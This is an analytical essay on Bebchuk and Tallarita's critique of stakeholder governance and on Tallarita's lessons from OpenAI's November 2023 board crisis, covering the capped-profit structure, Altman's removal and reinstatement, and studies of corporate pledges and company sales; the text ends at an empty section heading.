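# Bebchuk and Tallarita's critique of stakeholder governance and the OpenAI board crisis

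## How OpenAI was governed and what happened in November 2023

Whether a company's legal structure can make it put a social mission above profit is an old question in corporate law. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, became the best-known test of it in November 2023, when the directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed within five days to take him back. Three years earlier, the Harvard law scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita had argued that corporate leaders will protect other groups only as far as doing so benefits shareholders. In December 2023, Tallarita drew lessons from the crisis for AI companies. How far the crisis supports their argument depends on who held power at OpenAI and why the directors acted as they did.

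### Boards, duties and corporate forms

A board of directors has final legal authority over a corporation. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who acts as its delegate. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by two practising lawyers and a governance scholar, stresses that the board must monitor a chief executive "no matter how valuable he or she is". Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty for the benefit of someone else or of a purpose. In an ordinary company, they owe this duty to the corporation and its shareholders, who elect them and can vote them out.

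A nonprofit corporation has no owners, and its directors owe their duty to its mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in 2026 that a nonprofit's board may properly discharge its chief executive if it decides he is not advancing the mission. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Under Delaware's statute, directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. Fan and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that the statute attaches no particular weight to the benefit and leaves the balancing to the board.

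OpenAI's business became a PBC only in October 2025. What it had in 2023 was stranger, and on paper a good deal stricter.

### The structure of 2019

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. "It's not like we have a duty to shareholders", Altman said at the time, in an interview that Fan and Nguyen quote. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and a nonprofit cannot sell shares. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company.

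The subsidiary was a limited partnership, a form in which a general partner runs the business while limited partners contribute money or work and share the returns. The nonprofit controlled the general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, and all of them signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to its charter came before their financial stake. The charter is OpenAI's statement of its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

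The cap limited each investor's return to a multiple of the investment, set at 100 for the first round. Someone who put in $1 million in that round could receive at most $100 million, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. The 100-times cap would limit returns only if the company succeeded on an enormous scale. Until returns reached the cap, investors and staff had the same interest in profit as those at any other company.

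Two further rules protected the directors' independence. Only a minority of them could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on matters where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, bylaws dating from January 2016 let only the directors add or remove directors. The board had eight members in March 2019 and six by November 2023, when four made a majority. The six were Altman, the chair Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

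Microsoft, the largest investor, put in $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, a significant part of it as cloud computing rather than cash. Fan and Nguyen write that instead of ordinary shares, it held a right to up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered a certain portion of its money. The cap applied to Microsoft too. Unusually, its licences would not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote.

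Microsoft had other means of pressure. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, noted that Microsoft could withhold the computing power that OpenAI's technology ran on. Newsday reported that Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to much of the existing technology, which it would keep even if OpenAI's workforce disappeared. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that the investors had little formal voice in governance, "but they have a lot to say because they provide the capital."

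### From dismissal to return

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors removed Altman in a video call. Brockman, who chaired the board, was not on the call. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded, after "a deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work. The directors gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chair but meant to keep him as an employee, and he resigned the same day. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, heard the news about a minute before the public did.

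By Saturday investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return, and there were reports that the board was willing to have him back. Employees had money as well as jobs at stake, because a pending share sale would have let them turn part of their holdings into cash. On 18 November Reuters carried a report that the dismissal had put this "$86 billion share sale" in jeopardy. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites the report in a letter about OpenAI's nonprofit status. The $86 billion was the value that the sale would have put on the whole company. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) reported that the company assured employees over the same weekend that the cause of the dismissal was a "breakdown in communications" and not malfeasance or anything to do with its safety practices.

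Murati tried to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming service Twitch.

Microsoft announced on Monday 20 November that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research laboratory. It also offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI, and a Microsoft executive promised to match their pay. That day nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed an open letter threatening to resign, and perhaps follow Altman to Microsoft, unless the directors reinstated the two men and then stepped down. Sutskever signed it too, three days after voting to remove Altman. Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of 700 employees signed, Confino reports more than 700 of roughly 750, and Newsday puts the workforce at 770. On any of these figures, more than nine in ten signed. The signatories accused the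 board of undermining the mission and rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast for safety. The signatures don't show how many people signed out of conviction, out of loyalty or with the share sale in mind.

The directors' legal position had not changed since Friday, as no investor could outvote them and no court had intervened. But the company's value lay in its researchers, computing power and technology. Microsoft was ready to hire the researchers, supplied the computing power and held a licence to the technology. If the staff had carried out their threat, the directors would have kept full authority over a company with little value left.

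On 21 November, Aspan (2023) wrote in Fortune that the firing was "a rare reversal of the usual power dynamics" between purpose and profit. Late that evening, California time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. It was already 22 November on the east coast, where Gordon (2023) reported the news before two in the morning in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, so later accounts differ on the date. Altman was formally reinstated on 29 November, as Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*. Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to stay. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not, for the time being, to the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer position,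 which it gave up in July 2024. In a message to staff on 29 November, which OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee.

Altman later told a podcast interviewer that the directors had been legally entitled to dismiss him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer in 2026, he added that the outgoing directors had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed their own successors, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. Both accounts are right, since nobody violated the 2019 structure and the directors used their powers under it to undo their own decision.

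### Why the directors acted

The crisis would be a clear case of commercial pressure overturning a safety decision if the directors had dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous product, but it is harder to say what kind of decision was overturned if they had simply stopped believing him.

The new board commissioned an inquiry from the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 and announced the result on 8 March 2024. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, they attributed the dismissal to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. They concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct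 did not require his removal. They also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the review found that the old board had acted in good faith.

These findings deserve weight, but they come from an inquiry run by one side of the dispute. Taylor and Summers, who supervised it, got their board seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted that OpenAI kept the full report private. Altman rejoined the board on the day the summary appeared.

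Sworn testimony came two years later, in a lawsuit that Musk filed in 2024. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists the defendants as Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, whom Musk accused of betraying the nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. According to the law professor Stavros Gadinis, writing in Fortune, the jury found on 18 May that Musk had waited too long to sue, which ended the case.

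The verdict did not resolve the dispute over Altman's candour, but several witnesses had testified about it. Toner said by video that the crisis began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. She said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying" and accusing Altman of setting executives against one another. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports both accounts, along with Altman's reply that he believes he is "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". McCauley spoke of lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers, and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

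In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati says that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite. Yet she had wanted him to stay in 2023 because she feared that the company would fall apart. Sutskever gave a similar reason for changing sides, saying that he signed the employees' letter to try to save OpenAI from destruction. Two of the most prominent people who worked for Altman's return therefore did so without changing their minds about his honesty, so the letter is poor evidence that the directors were wrong about him.

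The accounts also differ on how carefully the board proceeded. The board said in its statement that it had conducted a deliberative review. WilmerHale accepted that the statement accurately gave the board's decision and reasons, but found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer. Sutskever had been considering his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, though the dismissal itself could still have been hasty.

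The conflict over safety is harder to resolve. Journalists initially supposed that the board thought Altman was rushing products to market, but WilmerHale's summary directly contradicts this. In the reported testimony, none of the directors who voted to dismiss him named a dangerous product that they had acted to stop. Musk's lawyers came closest to identifying one when they contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. However, they asked Schizer to assume this for his expert opinion and did not present it as the directors' reason for the dismissal.

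The former directors described a board that lacked the information it needed to oversee the company. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that it was not told about the release beforehand. McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight of the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Directors who depend on the chief executive for their knowledge of the products cannot judge whether those products are safe if they do not believe him. WilmerHale's finding that no product prompted the dismissal is therefore compatible with McCauley's testimony that the directors thought the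 mission was at risk. But the link to safety rests mostly on what the directors said afterwards, since their statement of 17 November 2023 cited Altman's lack of candour and did not mention safety.

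## Bebchuk and Tallarita's case against stakeholder governance

The directors who dismissed Altman had a duty to a mission, and no investor could vote them out. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) wrote *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* about the far more common kind of company, whose shareholders elect the board. They had circulated a draft by early 2020, a few months after the heads of many of America's largest companies promised to run them for everyone's benefit. By "stakeholders" they mean everyone a company affects other than its shareholders, such as employees, customers, suppliers, communities and the environment. "Stakeholderism" is their name for the view that society should encourage and trust directors and executives to serve these groups as well as shareholders. The traditional alternative is shareholder primacy, the view that directors should run a company for its shareholders'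 benefit.

Bebchuk and Tallarita call themselves "friends, not foes, of stakeholder interests", and they disagree with scholars who would leave the protection of workers and customers to markets and private contracts. They want governments to protect these groups through labour law, consumer regulation and carbon taxes. They object only to relying on corporate leaders, meaning directors and top executives, to protect them voluntarily.

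Colin Mayer, an Oxford professor and prominent supporter of stakeholderism, replied that Bebchuk and Tallarita had asked the wrong question by looking for the most profitable arrangement instead of the best one for society. They answered that they were asking the same question as Mayer and had reached a different conclusion. They are right on this point, because someone who cared nothing for profit could accept their argument if it describes corporate leaders correctly.

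### Stakeholders as means and as ends

Some stakeholderists want corporate leaders to look after stakeholders because doing so benefits shareholders in the long run. A company that treats its staff badly, for example, will struggle to keep them. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to consider employees, the community and the environment, but in order to make the company succeed for its shareholders. Lawyers call this "enlightened shareholder value", and Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that it is no different from ordinary shareholder value. Both principles require treating a group well when, and only when, that raises long-term shareholder value. The finance scholar Alex Edmans objected that directors need the reminder because effects on stakeholders are intangible and uncertain. Bebchuk and Tallarita replied that the value of a brand is just as intangible, yet nobody proposes to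 write brands into a statement of corporate purpose.

What Bebchuk and Tallarita call pluralistic stakeholderism treats each group's welfare as an end in itself, so directors may favour employees even when shareholders lose by it. Mayer holds this view, and Bebchuk and Tallarita also attribute it to Einer Elhauge of Harvard Law School. The Cornell Law Review announced a response from Elhauge as well. More than thirty American states have adopted a similar approach in constituency statutes, which let directors weigh stakeholder interests in decisions such as selling the company.

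Conflicts between the groups are common. A company that already pays enough to attract and keep good employees could raise wages further by cutting its dividend, which would make employees better off and shareholders worse off. A pluralist board would have to decide how far to go, and stakeholderists have offered no method for deciding. They also have not settled who counts as a stakeholder. Of the 32 constituency statutes in force at the end of 2019, 31 named employees, 22 named local communities and two named the environment, while 14 let directors consider any other group or factor. If a company moves a factory, it is unclear whether its directors should weigh the gains of the town that receives it against the losses of the town it leaves.

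Directors therefore settle these questions at their own discretion, and almost nobody can review what they decide. Under the business judgment rule, courts avoid second-guessing directors' decisions, and stakeholderists don't propose to let stakeholders sue. Bebchuk and Tallarita thus see little practical difference between a law that permits directors to weigh stakeholder interests and one that requires it. Mayer objected that leaders often have to make hard choices without clear answers, so the difficulty is no reason to reject stakeholderism. Bebchuk and Tallarita agreed, but they raise the difficulty to show that the results depend on how leaders use their discretion, which in turn depends on their incentives.

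### What leaders stand to gain and lose

Bebchuk and Tallarita examined what leaders were paid for at the 20 American public companies whose chief executives sat on the Business Roundtable's board when the association issued its pledge to stakeholders in 2019. If any companies had begun to reward service to stakeholders, these were good candidates. In 2018, shares and similar awards made up 56% of the average pay of their non-executive directors. None of the companies mentioned stakeholders among its criteria for setting directors' pay.

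On average, 91% of the chief executives' pay depended on performance, mostly through share awards and bonuses tied largely to financial results. Three of the 20 bonuses used a quantified stakeholder measure. Marriott gave employee satisfaction a weight of 1% and guest satisfaction 2%. Duke Energy gave 0.5% to environmental incidents, 1.6% to customer satisfaction and 19% to employee safety, the only substantial weight in the sample. Eastman, a chemical company, included three safety measures but assigned them no specific weight. None of the three companies measured wages or job security.

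Leaders also risk losing their jobs when shareholders are unhappy. Shareholders dissatisfied with a company's returns can start a proxy fight, in which they put up their own candidates for the board. Vyacheslav Fos and Margarita Tsoutsoura, whose research Bebchuk and Tallarita cite, estimated that such a contest costs the median sitting director between $1.3 million and $2.9 million in lost income. A low share price also attracts activist hedge funds, which buy a stake in a company and press for changes in how it is run, and takeover bids, after which outside directors typically lose their seats. Chief executives are more likely to lose their jobs when the share price does badly, and those who find new executive jobs tend to get worse ones. Employees, customers and communities have no vote on directors and no comparable power to remove them.

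Bebchuk and Tallarita think that leaders often put themselves first and that shareholders have too little control over them. But they argue that leaders' interests are substantially linked to those of shareholders and hardly at all to those of stakeholders. Leaders should therefore not be expected to help stakeholders beyond the point where doing so benefits shareholders.

There are two obvious objections to this conclusion. One is that shareholders may care about workers or the climate, as the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have argued. Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that pay packages reward leaders for financial returns, not for serving shareholders' moral concerns. The other is that norms might change. Mayer and Leo Strine, who was chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court when the Roundtable made its pledge, would legally require directors to give stakeholders independent weight,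 and both expect boardroom norms to follow the law even if no court enforces it. Bebchuk and Tallarita answer that strong incentives support the norm of serving shareholders, whereas a norm of balancing interests would have to work against those incentives, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a board had honestly tried to follow it. They add that if norms were enough, companies would not need to spend so much on pay packages that encourage executives to serve shareholders.

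Companies could change the incentives by tying pay to stakeholder measures. Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt this would work, because many effects on stakeholders are hard to measure and someone would still have to decide how much each group counts. Executives could also steer the choice towards targets they expected to meet anyway. Bebchuk repeated the warning in the Financial Times in August 2023, speaking about bonuses linked to ESG (environmental, social and governance) targets. According to an extract on the Harvard Law School Program on Corporate Governance's *News & Media* page, he said such targets let executives "obtain extra compensation when equity pay is not rewarding".

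### The Business Roundtable's pledge

The Business Roundtable, an association of the chief executives of large American companies, stated in 1997 that directors' paramount duty was to stockholders. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a new statement committing to lead their companies "for the benefit of all stakeholders". The public companies they led were worth more than $13 trillion. Newspapers called the statement a major philosophical shift.

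Bebchuk and Tallarita reasoned that a company planning a major change would have put it to its board. They contacted the public relations offices of 173 signatory companies and asked which person or body was the most senior to have approved signing. Of the 48 companies that gave a clear answer, 47 named the chief executive and one named the board.

Only 28% of the companies answered, so the survey cannot show how common board approval was among all the signatories. Bebchuk and Tallarita see no reason why companies with board approval would have been less likely to answer, and it is hard to think of one, since board approval would have made the pledge look more serious. The Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, did not dispute the result. He told the Financial Times that most signatories believed they were already trying to run their companies this way and so did not need to ask their boards.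 Bebchuk and Tallarita rightly treat this as a concession that the pledge committed nobody to change. Bolten's answer doesn't prove their further claim that these companies helped stakeholders only when doing so was profitable, because a chief executive who had always put employees first could have said the same thing.

The companies' governance guidelines are better evidence on that question. These official documents, which boards usually approve, often state what directors should aim for. Bebchuk and Tallarita read the guidelines of the same 20 companies in September 2020, thirteen months after the pledge. Ten companies had amended theirs since then, and nine of those had left their wording on corporate purpose unchanged. The tenth, S&P Global, added that addressing stakeholders' concerns advances shareholders' interests, which treats stakeholders as a means to that end. JPMorgan Chase,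 whose chief executive chaired the Roundtable at the time of the pledge, kept a sentence about overseeing management "on behalf of the Firm's shareholders". Two companies, Cummins and International Paper, had guidelines that gave weight to stakeholders, but they had adopted that language long before 2019, and it echoed their states' constituency statutes.

Many signatories may not have been free to do more. About 70% of the American companies that joined were incorporated in Delaware, where directors must, as Strine had written, make stockholder welfare "their sole end". Neither the Roundtable nor the Delaware companies mentioned this constraint.

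### Who gained when leaders sold their companies

Pledges and guidelines are not evidence of conduct, so Bebchuk and Tallarita worked with Kobi Kastiel of Tel Aviv University to study company sales in states with constituency statutes, which already allowed directors to do what stakeholderists want them to do. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021) examined every sale they could identify from 2000 to 2019 in which a private equity firm paid at least $50 million for a public company covered by such a statute. They found 110 sales in 17 states and read the sale agreements and the documents that the companies had sent to shareholders.

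They studied sales to private equity buyers because these firms borrow heavily and have strong reasons to cut costs. Earlier research had found that employment at public companies fell by 13%, relative to comparable firms, in the two years after such a purchase. Directors who cared about employees therefore had good reason to seek protection for them. They also had time and some bargaining power. The median sale took 172.5 days from first contact to signing, and sellers got better terms than the buyer's first offer in 78% of the sales. The table shows what each group received.

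| Group | What it got from the 110 sales |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | An average premium of 30% over the earlier share price (median 25%) |
| Executives | Payments averaging $24.5 million per management team (median $8 million), besides the gains on their own shares |
| Non-executive directors | Payments averaging $1.8 million per board (median $1 million), besides the gains on their own shares |
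| Employees | Limits on dismissals in at most five sales; in 68%, a promise to maintain the pay and benefits of those kept on, typically for a year |
| Local communities | A pledge to keep the headquarters in place in 8% of sales, and to continue local investment or philanthropy in 4% |
| Customers | A promise to respect the existing privacy policy, in one sale |
| Suppliers, creditors, the environment | Nothing |

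The number of sales that limited dismissals is slightly uncertain, because the working draft gives five in its text but 3% in its table, which would be about three. These limits had little force, because the agreement in every one of these sales expressly prevented employees and other outsiders from enforcing any promise made for their benefit. The same was true of 94% of all the sales.

The 2013 sale of the food company Heinz shows how little a pledge could be worth. The buyers promised to keep its headquarters in place and continue its local investment or philanthropy. Two months after the sale closed, the combined company announced 600 job cuts in the United States and Canada, including 350 in Pittsburgh, described in the sale documents as the global home of the Heinz brand. Heinz's executives received $179 million in connection with their jobs and another $214 million for their shares.

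Bebchuk and colleagues did not compare these sales with similar ones in states without constituency statutes. They argue that they had no need to, because a law cannot have produced protections that hardly exist. This is sound for written terms, but directors might have helped stakeholders in ways the agreements don't record, such as refusing to sell. They consider this implausible, since directors who worried about employees could have negotiated protections and still made a profitable sale. Their answer works if the buyer can make the company more efficient. If the buyer's profit would come mainly from cutting jobs and wages, there may be no deal that protects employees and still attracts the buyer, and a conscientious board would refuse to sell. The study contains only completed sales, so it can't show how often boards refused for this reason.

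The authors also consider explanations other than incentives for the result. Leaders may have been unsure what the statutes allowed, or feared that courts would follow Revlon, a Delaware doctrine that favours shareholders when a company is sold. They may have worried that shareholders, who have to approve a sale, would reject a lower price. Or, as Mayer suggested in a debate with one of the authors in June 2020, they may have been following the shareholder-centred norms of the time. The authors reject all four explanations. On norms, they point out that the most recent sales contained no more protection than the older ones, despite years of talk about stakeholders. They accept that norms could still change.

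A sale is also unusual because leaders who are about to sell a company may no longer need the goodwill of its staff and customers, as they do while they run it. Buyers had expressly committed to keep the chief executive or other top executives in only a third of these sales. The study is therefore strong evidence of how leaders use their discretion when they sell, but weaker evidence of how they use it from day to day.

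### Less accountable managers and weaker regulation

Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that stakeholderism would be harmful, not just ineffective, first because it would make managers less accountable. Directors who claim to serve everyone can justify almost any decision, and can ask investors to defer to them for the sake of employees or the community. Shareholders would lose some control without stakeholders gaining any. Bebchuk and Tallarita expect managers to perform worse as a result, leaving less wealth for everyone to share. They also point out that managers helped bring about the constituency statutes by lobbying for protection against hostile takeovers.

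Aneil Kovvali, then at the University of Chicago, and William Savitt of the law firm Wachtell Lipton see shareholder pressure as the problem. In *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, they write that business leaders have had to focus too heavily on share prices and quarterly earnings, at the expense of their businesses and society. They accept that a more inclusive model would not solve every problem but think it would strengthen the corporation's legitimacy. They describe Bebchuk's prescription as "doing nothing". That is unfair, because he and Tallarita call for new labour, consumer and climate laws, though they would leave the purpose of the corporation as it is. The disagreement over short-termism is about evidence. Bebchuk had argued in 2013 that shielding boards from shareholders does not improve long-term results.

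The second predicted harm is weaker pressure for regulation. If campaigners believe that companies will cut emissions voluntarily, they may spend their time persuading chief executives instead of lobbying for a carbon tax. Politicians who prefer not to act would also have an excuse to wait. Martin Lipton, a supporter of stakeholderism and a lawyer at Savitt's firm, wrote with colleagues in 2020 that new laws were "unnecessary if companies and investors embrace stakeholder capitalism". Bebchuk and Tallarita show that the motive exists, but they don't measure the effect, and their account of how campaigners and politicians would respond is a prediction.

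Mayer replied that regulation has limits too, because companies lobby hard against any rule that would reduce their profits. Bebchuk and Tallarita found this ironic, and asked why corporate leaders who fight laws that would protect stakeholders at the expense of profits would make that sacrifice voluntarily. They accepted that reform is difficult but said it does happen, citing the creation of America's Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the financial crisis. Their reply exposes a weakness in Mayer's position but leaves one in their own, because when lobbying defeats a law, stakeholders go unprotected whether or not anyone believed in stakeholderism.

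### Electing different directors and writing down a purpose

Much of Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument rests on shareholders' votes, but they doubt that giving votes to stakeholders in general would solve the problem. Someone would have to decide how many seats each group deserved. A large company's customers are scattered and constantly changing, and it is unclear who would vote on behalf of the climate. Directors from a group with few seats could always be outvoted, and a board of rival delegates might reach deadlock. These problems are less serious if only employees get seats, because a company knows who its employees are and can hold an election among them. The Accountable Capitalism Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2018, would have reserved some board seats for employees' representatives, as some European countries do. But Bebchuk and Tallarita point out that if only employees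 were added, no director would have a reason to protect other stakeholders.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also consider making it harder for shareholders to remove directors, without giving that power to another group. They think this would free leaders to pursue their own interests and give them no new reason to serve stakeholders.

Finally, Bebchuk and Tallarita briefly discuss benefit corporations, the family of company forms that includes the public benefit corporation. Their article is about standard public companies, so their view of benefit corporations is an inference from the incentive argument, not a finding about such firms. A benefit corporation's stated purpose removes any doubt that its leaders may consider stakeholders, but Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that a lack of permission was never what held leaders back. In the model that Strine defends, shareholders alone still elect the directors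 and courts still defer to them, so leaders have the same discretion and incentives as before. They conclude that a stated purpose "should not be expected to deliver material benefits to stakeholders" by itself. The words "by itself" matter for OpenAI, which in 2023 had both a stated purpose and a board that investors had no power to elect.

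## What Tallarita concluded from the OpenAI crisis

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, Tallarita (2023) drew five lessons and "one dire warning" from the crisis. Harvard Business Review published the article on 5 December, six days after OpenAI formally reinstated Altman. Three years earlier, he and Bebchuk had explained why leaders who answer to shareholders will not put anyone else's interests first. OpenAI's directors did not answer to shareholders, but they still could not uphold their decision to remove Altman.

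### Constraining investors and executives

Tallarita's first lesson is that a company serious about a social purpose cannot rely on ordinary corporate governance. Such a company "must constrain the power of both investors and executives", he wrote, according to Board Agenda's summary of the article. Profit and the social purpose will sometimes conflict. The law scholar Matteo Gatti, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2024, explains that profit is likely to take priority when the financial rewards are as large as OpenAI's.

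OpenAI's 2019 rules dealt thoroughly with investors, who had no vote, but did much less about executives. In November 2023, three of the six directors were senior executives, and the other three depended on Altman for information about the products. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter start from the opposite worry, that self-appointed individuals can override the investors who fund the work.

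The second lesson is that the profit motive is hard to contain, even with an inventive structure. Gatti reports two reasons. The people who planned OpenAI's structure may have had no real incentive to close off every route to profit, given the size of the investments. And a company that closed off every route would attract less capital than competitors that left the matter vague. Tallarita accepted that a "waterproof solution" might be possible but wrote that nobody had yet designed one.

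### Amoral drift

Tallarita calls the pull towards profit "amoral drift". Hart and Zingales (2017) introduced the term in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, where it refers more narrowly to the effect of takeover bids on a company whose shareholders care about more than money.

In their numerical example, a company can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage. Shareholders who weigh each dollar of damage at more than five-sixths of a dollar of profit would vote for the clean option. Suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the whole company and announces that anyone who holds out will later have to sell for less. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the result, and so feels hardly responsible for it. If the bid succeeds, those who sold do better than those who held out. If it fails, those who sold can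 buy their shares back for less than they received. So they all sell, even if most of them would have voted for the clean option, and the bidder makes $30. Nobody has a similar reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up, because the buyer would pay $150 for a business that would then earn $100.

Hart and Zingales thought that American law had already weakened this mechanism. Boards can force a hostile bidder to win a shareholder vote, and bidders can no longer easily pay holdouts much less than other shareholders. But Hart and Zingales expected some drift to continue because they thought many directors mistakenly believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value.

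Neither cause applied to OpenAI, which had no shareholders who could sell control without the directors' approval and whose directors had a duty to the mission. Tallarita was therefore using the term more broadly, to mean market pressure through any channel. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, credits him with first applying it to AI companies. In his account, Microsoft's job offer had the effect of a takeover bid, because hiring Altman and his colleagues would have been much like buying OpenAI without paying its owners.

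### Control over a company whose staff can leave

A board legally controls the company's property, contracts and appointments, but employees can resign and take much of what they know with them. However tightly founders bind a company to a mission, another firm can hire its employees and use their knowledge "free from these constraints", as Tallarita put it.

In a hypothetical version of the board's problem, the directors of an AI company care only about safety. They value a safe company under a new chief executive at 10, the company under its present chief executive at 4, and a company whose staff have all left at 0. If the staff would stay after a dismissal with probability *p*, dismissing the chief executive has an expected value of 10 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 10*p*. Keeping him has a value of 4, so dismissal is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 0.4.

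Let *p* start at 0.8, since people seldom give up good jobs over a change at the top. Dismissal is then worth 8, twice as much as doing nothing. If a large competitor offers every employee a job at the same pay, leaving becomes easier, *p* falls to 0.5, and dismissal is worth 5. Suppose also that the employees are about to sell some of their shares in the company, but the buyers will withdraw if the chief executive goes. The employees now have a financial reason to want him back, so *p* falls to 0.2. Dismissal is then worth only 2, and the directors keep him, even though no investor has voted and the directors care about safety as much as they did at the start.

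The result also depends on how much the board values a company whose staff have left. If the staff would carry on the same work at a competitor with no safety mission, the directors might count that as a loss, say −5. Dismissal is then worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which exceeds 4 only if *p* is above 0.6. But directors who believed that breaking up the company would make the world safer might value that outcome above 4, in which case the staff's threat to leave would not deter them.

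Shares can discourage employees from leaving, because those who leave may forfeit part of an award. At OpenAI, however, Altman's dismissal put the value of the shares at risk. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, outside investors were pulling out of purchases of employees' shares and considering whether to value the company's equity at zero. Employees could protect their holdings by getting Altman back, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave credible. In February 2024, with Altman in charge again, employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year.

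The chapter calls such employees "superstakeholders" because they have a large claim on future profits and the company cannot do without their work. Microsoft was also a superstakeholder, as an investor and supplier. Altman had said in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Employees who receive only a salary usually prefer a stable company, because they may lose their jobs if a risky plan fails and gain little if it succeeds. Shares give them a reason to favour the riskier and more profitable plan. But startups have little else to offer, since they are short of cash and banks generally won't lend to them. On this argument, OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from shareholders while giving a stake in profits to the people and suppliers they most depended on.

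In slides for a law class, Gadinis (2026) says the board of the capped-profit company kept formal control "until investors overwhelm it". This account leaves out the employees, without whom Microsoft's job offer would have had no effect.

### Whether the directors defeated themselves

Perhaps the structure was adequate and the directors used it badly. They gave staff no example of what Altman had done wrong, and WilmerHale found that they had acted in a hurry. The Harvard Law Review chapter speculates that the directors misjudged the power of employees and Microsoft because they were so far removed from daily business.

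In the invented example, *p* depends partly on what the directors say and do. A board with a documented case and a permanent successor ready might have kept *p* above 0.4. Microsoft would still have wanted to hire the staff, and the employees would still have wanted the share sale, but a better-prepared board might have persuaded enough people to stay, especially since Murati and Sutskever shared the directors' doubts.

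One crisis is not enough to show which of these explanations is right. It is good evidence that a mission-controlled company can fail under a badly prepared board, but much weaker evidence that inventive structures in general will fail. The objection weakens the rest of Tallarita's advice less, because that advice is largely about what directors need besides legal power.

### Incentives, profit and cognitive distance

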